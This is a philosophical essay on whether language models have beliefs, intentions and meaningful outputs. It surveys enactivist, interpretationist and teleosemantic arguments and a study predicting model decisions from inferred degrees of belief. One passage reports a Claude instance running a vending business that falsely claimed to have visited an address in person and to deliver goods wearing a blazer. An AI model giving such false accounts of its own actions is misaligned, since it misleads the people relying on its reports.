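Theories that derive content from norms risk circularity, because following a norm seems to require a thought about what the norm demands, and that thought would already have content. Ur-intentionality is supposed to break the circle, because a toddler can look at an animal with her father and adjust to his reaction without representing either of them. *The primacy of skilled intentionality* (2015) disputes Hutto and Satne's account of this early stage and proposes another. Evidence that some animals without language have sophisticated cognitive abilities also makes it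 harder to restrict content to speakers.

In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin reply to the charge that they have made content mysterious. They say the hard problem of content is impossible to solve only for naturalists who allow themselves too few resources. A more relaxed naturalist can also use what developmental psychologists and anthropologists learn about how people come to share norms.

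Hutto relies on Davidson's interpreter to account for the content of a speaker's thoughts. Someone may believe that Canberra is Australia's capital without believing that the home of the Australian National University is, though they are the same city. An interpreter can tell the two beliefs apart by noticing which sentences the person accepts. A frog accepts no sentences, so an interpreter has no comparable evidence.

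### Objections to the division between basic and linguistic minds

Miłkowski also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They demand an explanation of content from anyone who attributes it to basic minds, but are more lenient about language. If they applied the same standard to both, he argues, they would have to accept either that basic minds have content or that nothing does.

Van den Herik also thinks the division is untenable, and would deny that even linguistic thought has content. He argues that the main function of language is to coordinate what people do, whereas Hutto treats it as an abstract system of symbols that represent the world. Words work because they evoke people's past dealings with the world and each other, and conversation also depends on gesture, facial expression and tone of voice. He thinks interpreters who assign a word a fixed meaning mistake a result of how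 people use it for a property of the word.

If van den Herik is right, neither people nor models have thoughts with content. They would differ instead in how much of the activity of using language they take part in, and text preserves only a little of that activity. However, "Language does not represent the world" looks like an attempt to say something true about language, and it is hard to see how it could succeed if no sentence represents anything.

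Noë, writing in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2021, objects from within enactivism that Hutto and Myin leave out too much. He thinks the chief problem about the mind is presence, the fact that the world shows up for us in thought and experience. He argues that Hutto and Myin sidestep this problem and end up with reductionism and eliminativism. Describing how a fielder's running responds to the ball's movement doesn't explain how the ball is present to her. Hutto and Myin can reply that they deny content but not experience. But if Noë is right about the problem, explaining how people acquire shared norms won't solve it, and a model could use sentences about Canberra correctly without Canberra being present to it in any way.

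### Applying the view to language models

Hutto and Myin's two books predate today's chatbots, so applying their view to language models means extending it. On their account, a person starts with a basic mind and acquires content by learning public practices. A language model has no body with which to engage the world, and it starts with the written products of those practices. Pretraining resembles natural selection in that it preserves changes that improve performance, but the performance it improves is text prediction. If this history gives the model's states any target, the target is more likely to be the next token than a city or a dog.

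One could still argue that the model takes part in the practices that give rise to content. When it writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, users correct it by the same standard they apply to each other. They also rely on its statements, repeat them and ask it for reasons. If content depends on public norms rather than on what is inside the speaker, perhaps it is enough that the model's statements are subject to those norms and mostly satisfy them.

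One could say that a language model only reproduces the traces of human practices. When a father tells his daughter "No, that's a fox", he is correcting her mistake while they both look at the fox. A model gets the sentence without the fox, and the mistake was not its own. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that models train on linguistic traces of human practices but do not participate in them in the embodied and social way that people do.

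Hutto and Myin's wording favours this more sceptical reading, because they describe minds with content as built on top of basic ones. But they may be describing only how humans acquired content, which would not rule out other routes. The underlying disagreement between the two readings is about what it takes to master a practice. Users hold a model to norms, but this does not show that the model takes part in a practice, since people also call a slow clock wrong and the clock takes no part in the practice of telling the time. A participant would have to treat a mistake as a reason to change. A model that passed the test suggested by McGeer's view, which uses good and bad objections, would therefore behave more like a participant than the clock does. Enactivists who think that participation requires a living body will not accept this as sufficient.

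Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, give the most detailed enactivist case against counting models as participants in language. They grant that people and models both learn from language that is shared, public and historical. But they think claims about models' linguistic abilities assume that a language is a complete thing and that a dataset can capture everything essential about it. They compare language to a river, because a sample of the water, however large, is not a river. Enactivists call the activity of using language "languaging", and Birhane and McGann argue that it has three features that models lack.

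When words fail, two people can turn to something they both see or have both felt, and agree again on what they are talking about. A language model has no body, so it has no such experience to share. Birhane and McGann compare using one to playing a video game that creates new landscape wherever the player walks. The landscape never runs out, but objects in it blur when the player walks right up to them.

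Some enactivists also argue that language models do not participate in conversation. People steer a conversation together, and one study found that someone asks for clarification about every 84 seconds. A model learns from a fixed body of text that it does not contribute to while learning, and on their account its outputs only rework that text.

Living things are also precarious, meaning that the processes that sustain them tend to break down unless they act. Conversation puts people at risk too, since they can lose face, friends or work, whereas a model risks nothing when it writes. Birhane and McGann illustrate all three features with "algospeak", the substitutes people invent to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "dead" or "leg booty" for "LGBT". Users urgently wanted to discuss these subjects, and others understood the new words because they shared the experience behind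 them. They argue that a model can adopt such a word from a prompt but has no need that would lead it to invent one.

The argument from precariousness is the strongest of these because it does not depend on how well a model performs. Some of the other evidence will become outdated as developers train models to keep the thread of a conversation or ask more questions. Birhane and McGann show ChatGPT losing the thread in April 2023, and cite a study in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. If a model without these faults would still not be participating, then asking few questions does not explain why a model fails to participate.

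*Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that enactivists must respond to improvements in language models. Enactivists had long held that linguistic competence requires sense-making, which is having a meaningful perspective on the world, as living things do. Language models now have a kind of competence that this theory ruled out for them. Either models are sense-makers without a living body, or this competence does not require sense-making. The paper replies to Frank, Thompson and Gleiser, who wrote in 2024 that no AI system comes close to realising what is relevant. It says their position owes much of its persuasiveness to past failures of AI, and that models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge.

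The paper recommends accepting models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with their own embodiment, mediated by technology. It warns that separating competence from sense-making would undermine the enactivist claim that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience. But that claim could survive the separation. People might need lived experience to use language even if a machine can produce similar text by another method, just as hummingbirds must flap their wings to fly although aeroplanes don't. Birhane and McGann make a similar comparison between aircraft and animals to explain why a model's success reveals little about human language.

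### Meaning without mental states

If models can be competent without making sense of the world, their sentences might be about the world even though their activations are not. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends this possibility by separating what gives mental states content from what gives words meaning. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls on a beach has not used a sentence about Nero. Grindrod thinks we should use theories of language rather than theories of mind to determine whether a model is like the ant in this respect.

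Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model mental states about the world, because a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing would still become good at predicting the next word. Mollo and Millière (2023) use teleosemantic conditions to argue that models' internal states can be about the world, and suggest that later training, such as feedback on whether an answer is true, can give a model a function that involves the world. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should make the difference, when most of a model's impressive ability comes from pretraining. This objection is not strong, because a small adjustment can change a state's function without adding much ability.

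Grindrod approaches words through the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal directly with whatever bears the name and add information about it, which consumers draw on when they use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can use it to talk about him. A model would be a consumer of every name it uses. It can give, rephrase and expand on information about Canberra, but it depends for that information on people who have been there. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in the naming practice, but Grindrod considers a version without this requirement.

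Grindrod finds further support in Ruth Millikan's teleosemantic theory of language. Words and grammatical forms survive because using them serves both speakers and hearers. A declarative sentence has the function of giving the hearer a true belief, and it keeps this function even when the hearer doesn't believe it. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from a history of earlier uses, whatever is in the speaker's mind. Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to this history, because in pretraining the model becomes sensitive to the factors that led people to use them. An ant's marks in the sand don't belong to it, because they match a sentence only by coincidence. A crude program that chooses each word from the one before it doesn't qualify either, because it picks up too little about why people use words.

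*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, though these can be implicit and the speaker may be unable to put them into words. It claims that models cannot have even implicit intentions of this kind, so their outputs do not inherit meaning from earlier use. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) answer that an output needs little to be meaningful. People do have intentions when they communicate, but what they say can differ from what they have in mind. A man who says "The meeting is on Tuesday" when he means to say "Thursday" has still produced a sentence about Tuesday.

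This dispute affects self-ascriptions. If a model's outputs are meaningless, its statement "I believe Canberra is the capital of Australia" is neither true nor false, so no experiment could show it to be correct. A person's statement that the model has this belief could still be true or false. If Grindrod is right, the model's sentence does have a meaning, but he leaves open how context-dependent words such as "that" get their reference when no speaker intends or points to anything. "I" also depends on context, and his account of names doesn't settle whether it refers to the model, the persona or nothing.

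Freire and colleagues reply that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to models, it cannot justify ascribing mental properties to them. Grindrod would agree, since his aim was to explain meaning without such properties. Freire and colleagues also describe his view as involving a mapping between a model's internal states and the world, but in his account of declarative sentences, the mapping is between the sentence and the world. A sentence could be true of Canberra whatever the model's activations were like, so a model's ability to write meaningful sentences about its beliefs is not evidence that it has beliefs.

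### Reading a proposition off an activation

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a text treats Canberra as the capital of Australia, and they conclude that the model believes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" at that moment. On the radical enactivist view, this conclusion is unjustified, for the same reason that nobody can say exactly how the frog represents the fly. The pattern also covaries with "most writers say that Canberra is the capital" and "the next word is probably 'Canberra'", because these usually go together in the training text. Nothing in the pattern determines which of these sentences the researchers should choose.

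Freire and colleagues raise two related problems that don't depend on enactivism. Models with different designs may have similar activation patterns while responding to different properties of the input. Researchers may also decode information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use, although they can check this by editing the pattern and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Hutto and Myin could accept that the edit changed the answer and still deny that the pattern was ever true or false. If any proposition belongs to the model, an interpreter would have to find it in how the model uses sentences across many situations, as Davidson's interpreter does with people.

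An ascription can still track a state that has no content. When a forester says that a tree is eighty years old, her statement tracks the tree's rings, although only the statement can be true or false. Similarly, "the model believes that Canberra is the capital" could track an internal pattern that has no content about Canberra. Researchers who accept Hutto and Myin's view can therefore run the same experiments as other researchers, as long as they report what the pattern covaries with and what it causes, and don't treat the sentence they use to describe it as its content.

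## Arguments about beliefs in systems trained on human text

Hutto and Myin's argument concerns minds in general. Other philosophers argue from facts about language models, namely that developers train them to predict text written by people, and that the finished models answer questions, make odd mistakes and carry out plans.

### Predicting words and believing things

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against saying that these systems "know" or "believe" things. If you ask a friend who first walked on the Moon, she tells you about an astronaut. If you put the question to a bare language model, Shanahan argued, you are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how people have used words in an enormous body of text. His argument comes to this:

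1. A system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world.
2. A language model on its own only computes which words are likely to follow other words.
3. So a language model on its own has no beliefs about the world.

Shanahan accepted people casually saying that a chatbot "thinks" something, as they might say of a watch that shows the wrong time. He also allowed that a larger system built around a model, such as one that can consult outside sources or control a robot, might come closer to having beliefs. Many chatbots now search the web and examine users' photographs, so his argument applies to fewer of them than it did in 2022.

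Goldstein and Levinstein's reply also applies to bare models. They consider a similar argument from the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that believing something requires being able to give it up when strong evidence counts against it. In one study, GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as an ideal statistical reasoner would, and improved with more examples. They conclude that a model can revise its occurrent beliefs, although its weights, and any dispositional beliefs they encode, stay fixed.

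This shows that a model can respond to new text, which is less than Shanahan asked for. If a user writes that Australia has moved its capital to Perth, a model may answer as if that were true, with only the user's word as evidence. A person who reads the same claim in a letter has no better evidence, but can check it. Whether the model's revision is enough for belief depends on whether a believer must be able to check claims for itself.

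Shanahan developed his position in 2023, when he and two colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can talk about the character's beliefs without ascribing them to the model. In a later note he explained that he had not meant to reduce models to next-word prediction, as readers of his first paper had thought. He was concerned with how people use words like "believes", in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, and not with what minds are made of.

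### Mistakes as evidence against belief

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, start from the opposite default. They borrow Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. Nobody would need to see the pen-pal to conclude that he had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion merely because he turned out to be a machine. They then examine two ways of defeating the default.

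One is to point to a model's mistakes. Suppose a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor will suspect that she has memorised the answers. The corresponding argument about models has three steps:

1. A model with some ability should succeed at any task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at some of these tasks.
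3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good reasoning but point out that a failure can have other causes. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and never get the separate letters, in which case its mistake would come from the form of its input rather than from an inability to count.

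People also make mistakes that seem thoughtless. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a car crash kills a boy's father and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the user changed the story so that the mother had died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to have triggered a familiar answer, and we don't conclude that people who fall for the Moses question cannot reason.

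The "strawberry" excuse is good because anyone can test it by typing the word with spaces between its letters and seeing whether the model counts them better. Without such a test, a defender could excuse any failure, and the claim that the model has the ability would predict nothing.

A critic also has to decide how much a test question must differ from the training text. Changing the names in a false-belief story may leave it too close to stories in that text, while an entirely new story may be harder for reasons unrelated to understanding belief. It is also not always clear which failures are evidence that a model lacks beliefs. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. The absence of this discomfort in a model would show that it has no beliefs if the discomfort is part of what believing is, but not if it is only a common feature of human believers.

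### Explaining the output by its origin

The other way to defeat the default is to explain a model's output by where it came from. Critics use the origin of the output to argue either that we don't need beliefs to explain it or that beliefs could not have produced it. An argument that we don't need them runs as follows:

1. Developers trained the model to predict human text, which is full of sentences that express beliefs.
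2. This training is enough to explain why the model writes such sentences.
3. We should not assume that a system has beliefs if we can explain its behaviour without them.
4. So the sentences give us no reason to think that the model has beliefs.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the explanation from training counts against the explanation from belief only if the two compete and the one from training is better. Often they don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why someone reached for a glass, and it can still be true that the person reached for it because they were thirsty. Predicting the next word also covers many tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to do what looks like simple logic, and it might well learn to reason because reasoning helps it predict.

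Where the two explanations compete, the one from training is simpler, but it fits anything the model might write, so we can't use it to predict what the model will write next. If we suppose instead that the model can work out what other people believe, we can predict that it will pass new versions of the false-belief test and then check whether it does.

*Deflating Deflationism* concedes, however, that the argument may succeed against a model's reports of conscious experience. Shevlin, who co-wrote that paper, explains why self-reports are a special case in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). He draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who described information processing at several levels, including what a system is for, what procedure it follows and what physically carries the procedure out. Saying that a model "just multiplies matrices" describes it at one level, which leaves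 room for a psychological description at another. But when a model says that it is happy, its happiness and its training are competing explanations of what caused the sentence. The training text contains countless people saying that they are happy, which would lead the model to say so whether or not it was, so it would be a strange coincidence if the sentence were also true.

Shevlin adds that models make plainly false statements about themselves. When Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices, Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person. It also said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

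The human origin of the training text matters more for some of a model's sentences than for others. Most people who wrote about Canberra knew it was Australia's capital, so a model that learns from their text picks up information about Canberra, but what people wrote about their own feelings and desires contains no information about the model.

Some critics make a stronger claim, that beliefs could not have produced the output. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it and no model of the reader's mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what readers think and want because this helps it predict what they write or please the people who rate its responses. A critic would have to examine the model, not just describe its training, to show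 that it hasn't. Other versions of the argument rely on a disputed premise, such as that only something with a body can feel pain.

Grzankowski and colleagues propose that we may cautiously ascribe belief and desire to models, as some plausible theories define these states in undemanding terms, but should be much more careful about consciousness. They do not conclude that models have minds like ours. If Fodor's account leaves out something essential to human belief, a model that met its conditions would still have what they call an "F-belief", which they regard as a real mental state, though a simpler one than ours. Someone who thinks that belief requires more could agree with them about what is in the model, including that it has F-beliefs, and still deny that these are mental.

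### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a model has beliefs into two: whether it has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act. For the first, they collect the conditions that rival theories of representation impose and ask whether models meet each one, without choosing between the theories.

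Informational theories require internal states that covary with things in the world. The main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes used its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Causal theories also require these states to affect what the system does. When the researchers edited the activations to change how the model represented a square, its predicted moves changed as expected.

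On structural theories of representation, the relations between a system's states must mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired the names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes, and it could then pair names and codes for blues. The model seems to have learned from text how colours relate to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein think training also gives a model the history of selection that teleosemantic theories require.

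Fodor's requirement that representations interact in the ways folk psychology predicts is harder to meet. Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, and GPT-4o failed simple variants of a puzzle about what two people know about each other's knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such conditions can be met to different degrees. They think language models meet them much better than a robot vacuum cleaner, which may meet some of them slightly.

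The usual objection is that a system that has only received text cannot represent what the text is about. Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when an islander describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus will have no idea what she means. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what causes the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. A model is also causally connected to cats, because cats caused people to write about them.

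Together, the experiments make it hard to maintain that a system trained to predict sequences can represent only sequences. But they involve different models and subjects, and no single model in them meets every condition for any one belief. We can't infer from Othello-GPT's record of the board whether a chatbot has a comparable record of Australia's capital.

The evidence about action is less clear. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. Mei and colleagues found that an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after it had played the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein find stronger evidence in coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent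 believes that a test is failing and wants it to pass.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user sets the agent's goal, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and pretraining, post-training and the user's instructions may push the agent in different directions. The user's role is the least worrying, since a plumber whose customer asks him to mend a tap still wants to mend it. Conflict between training and instructions, or between stages of training, is more serious, because an interpreter needs a fairly consistent set of goals to ascribe. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question about action open.

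### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a far bolder conclusion without relying on any theory of representation. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which knows things, wants things and makes plans. Part of their argument runs:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
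3. Answering a question is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs and goals.

Most people who reject the conclusion will deny that ChatGPT really understands or answers anything, perhaps because it is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh is made of pigment and oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just pigment and oil. This answers the "just autocomplete" objection, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT understands questions. Cappelen and Dever rely on observation to show that. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it tells you, they say, you have seen it answer a question.

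They reply to those who distrust such observations that people are extraordinarily good at telling which things have minds. They put our success rate well above 99%, since we rarely think that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour is a machine. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did not fool people for long. A company vice-president who didn't realise he was typing to a chatbot called the exchange ridiculous after four of its replies. People have now talked to chatbots at far greater length, and many still conclude that chatbots say and believe things.

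A success rate from familiar cases may not carry over to new ones. A bank clerk who has never met a forgery may recognise real banknotes perfectly by the feel of the paper, but her record is little evidence of how she would do with notes made by someone who had studied that paper. Similarly, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person until recently, and developers have now trained models on human conversations. Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that we only detect people and then assume that people have minds. They answer that we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But those creatures usually talk, and models have been trained to reproduce that same cue.

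People also disagree about chatbots in a way they don't about refrigerators. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than other groups, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside, so the survey doesn't contradict them directly, but it raises doubt about whether everyone is detecting the same thing.

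Someone could instead accept that a chatbot answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever say that its correct answers would then look like a fluke. Yet a set of separate habits would also produce correct answers reliably, and dispositionalists and representationalists disagree in part about whether that amounts to knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever stress that they treat a model's linguistic behaviour as evidence of beliefs, and don't claim that having beliefs consists in behaving this way. They compare it to finding Jones standing over a body with a knife in his hand. He might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him. They also say that the philosophical questions don't depend on the details of ChatGPT's inner workings. This is difficult to reconcile with treating behaviour only as evidence, because what researchers find in the activations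 could be evidence too, just as examining the knife could provide more evidence about Jones.

Frankish also ascribes mental states to chatbots on the basis of what they do, but he ascribes much less. On his account, a chatbot is playing a "chat game", in which the aim is to respond to messages in a suitable, humanlike way. A person who says "The shop shuts at five" may want to inform you, hurry you or get rid of you, whereas the chatbot says it because it is a good move in the game. We could then predict that the chatbot will write "I want to help you" without ascribing any desire to help, since that is a suitable reply. Whether we should also ascribe a desire to help depends on whether doing so would predict anything that the desire to play the game does not. The two desires may be hard to tell apart in a chatbot that only talks. A coding agent provides more evidence, because its reply can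 suit the conversation perfectly even when its program doesn't work.

### Libraries, new names and missing intentions

Some people compare a language model to a library. A library passes on what people have written, and nobody thinks it believes what is in its books. If a model works the same way, its sentences can be meaningful and useful without expressing any belief of its own.

Unlike libraries, models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald, who named the library view "bibliotechnism" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), think its supporters can account for this. A photocopy of a book means something because the book does, although the photocopier intends nothing. A model's new sentence could similarly take its meaning from the human text the model was trained on, as long as the process that produces the sentence is sensitive to whether people could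 understand it.

They find new names harder to explain. Suppose a coding agent works through the night, finds a fault that nobody has noticed, and calls it "the Tuesday bug" in its notes. It goes on using the name, and in the morning a programmer reads the notes. The problem for the library view is this:

1. "The Tuesday bug" refers to that particular fault.
2. Nobody had ever used the name for that fault, so it could not have inherited its reference from human text.
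3. So something other than human text must explain why it refers to the fault.

If a person had written the notes, we would say that she intended the name to refer to the fault. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can say the same about the model, as long as beliefs and intentions explain its behaviour well. They add that having these states would not make the model conscious or even intelligent, since on an interpretationist view very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires.

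A supporter of the library view could deny that the name refers to anything until the programmer reads it. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye would go further. They argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words mean nothing because the model cannot have the intentions that meaning requires.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people judge that she has said something false, although her words would be true on the reading that everyone else finds natural. What she said seems to depend on what she had in mind. On their view, her concept of the animal only has to have led her to use the word, and she need not have thought about her intention.

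They argue that a model cannot have even this kind of intention, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. But only the initial vector is the same. Self-attention can then change it if "cricket" came earlier in the text. This removes one reason for thinking that the model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that does not depend on how models encode words. They imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but whose words mean quite different things. If its members had written the same texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and write the same sentences, so the meanings of the words would have made no difference to the model. But a community whose words meant such different things might not have had reason to write the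 same texts.

Mandelkern and Linzen, like Grindrod, think a model can borrow the reference of a name from the people who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name's reference requires intending to use the name as others do. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor.

They explain the apparent meaning of a model's sentences as "ersatz meaning". On their account, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words and choose the reading most likely to teach us something, so the programmer only pretends that "the Tuesday bug" refers to the fault. But if the agent's notes lead her straight to the fault, they must at least depend on it in a way that an accidental mark in the sand would not, whether or not we call this reference.

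Even if the notes were meaningless, the agent could still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who knows no French but recites French sentences from a phonetic script. She clearly has a mind, even if the sentences mean nothing when she says them.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

Shevlin sorts views about models by whether they treat ascriptions of mental states as true and as appropriate. People who regard models as mindless machines think the ascriptions are neither true nor appropriate. Those who take the "mere roleplay" view think the ascriptions are false but useful, like remarks about what Hamlet wants. Shevlin himself develops a third view, that models are minimal cognitive agents and we can sometimes truly ascribe limited beliefs and desires to them.

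Shevlin argues against the view that models are mindless machines by distinguishing between deep and shallow psychological concepts. Mental imagery is a deep concept because it is partly about how the mind does a task. Around 4% of people report having no mental imagery, yet they do well on tasks that most people solve by imagining an object turning. We say that these people manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Shevlin thinks that nausea and pain are also deep in this way, and that we shouldn't expect machines to have them. He takes belief and desire to be shallow, so systems with very different internal workings could have them.

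Shevlin's objection to the roleplay view is that a role normally needs an actor. We can predict what an angry character will do because an actor with real intentions is portraying the anger. If nothing in a model has intentions, we need another explanation of why treating it as a character works so well. One answer is that the model blindly combines patterns from human text, much as players in a Surrealist game each add to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of what the others drew. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less so for current assistants, which keep a fairly steady character while they search the web and respond to images.

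His own view is that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions. People, language models and simpler systems could then differ in how far they have beliefs, and we wouldn't need to draw a line between believers and everything else. This fits the mixed evidence about models better than a plain yes or no. To judge how accurate a particular ascription is, though, we would still have to specify the dimensions and measure them.

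### Disputes about models and disputes about belief

Some of these disputes would end if researchers understood everything that happens in a model's activations and had seen it respond to every kind of prompt. They would then know whether the model distinguishes the two meanings of "bat", whether it counts letters correctly when it can read them separately, and whether it uses a record of Australia's capital to answer questions.

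Other disputes would continue, because they concern what belief or intention requires. Shanahan's critics could agree with him about everything a bare model does and still disagree about whether a believer must be able to check its beliefs against the world. The same goes for whether feeling pain requires a body, or whether a model that meets Fodor's conditions has real beliefs or only F-beliefs.

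Surveys can settle only part of the argument between Cappelen and Dever and their critics. They can measure how people judge chatbots, but finding out how often those judgements are right would require an independent way of telling which chatbots have beliefs, and the two sides don't agree on one.

The argument from the origin of the training text also involves two questions. The first is whether training on human text could give a system beliefs, which depends partly on what beliefs are. The second is whether a particular model writes "I believe" because of some state it is in or would have written it anyway. Researchers could answer this second, causal question by changing the state and seeing whether the sentence changes, even if they never agreed to call the state a belief.

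## Whether ascribed beliefs and desires predict behaviour

Without looking inside a model, researchers can check whether ascribing a belief to it helps them predict what it will do. For an interpretationist, who thinks a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour, this comes close to checking whether the model has the belief. Researchers should infer the belief from some of the model's answers and use it to predict others, because anyone can think of a belief that fits an answer they have already read.

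### One number behind sixteen answers

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder ran a test of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had one yes-or-no unknown. The medical cases gave a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The game cases gave transcripts of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The survey cases described two versions of a survey experiment, and the unknown was whether version A had produced a higher average response than version B.

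For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, one as a number between 0 and 1, one as a choice of five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to weigh the downsides itself, and the other 12 told it what to aim for.

Those 12 prompts form four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. The second offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The third states that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. All three favour screening, or taking the bet, when the probability of disease, p, is above one third. The bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which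 is positive above that threshold. Under the third prompt, the expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is better above the same threshold. The other sets are built the same way for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

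logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model chooses "yes", and the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient. The slope β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely.

Suppose z is 0.6 and α is 0. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and their logarithm is about 0.41. With a slope of 4, the right-hand side is about 1.62, so the model chooses "yes" with a probability of 0.835. With a slope of 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.20 and the probability is only 0.55, so knowing z barely helps to predict the decision. A model with a very steep slope behaves almost as if it had a fixed cut-off, choosing "yes" whenever z is above it.

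The cut-off is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, where logit(z) = −α/β. The cut-off allows for something like a preference. A model might give an event a 60% probability and still turn down a bet on it at two to one. If it is equally reluctant to bet every time, this apparent incoherence is just a higher cut-off for bets, and z still predicts which bets it will accept.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the αs and βs from one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

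### How well the number predicts

They measured success mainly by concordance. If a model recommends screening one patient and not another, a good prediction gives the first patient the higher chance of a "yes". Concordance is the proportion of such pairs that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. The fit was much worse for small models. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

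The researchers also ran a harder test, predicting answers to a kind of prompt, or in a domain, that they had not used to fit the formula. For example, they fitted it to thresholds and costs and then predicted bets, or fitted it to kidney patients and Werewolf players and then predicted decisions about surveys. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. This is some evidence that capable models have more than a set of separate habits, since a habit of following screening rules would not by itself make a model bet sensibly on a survey.

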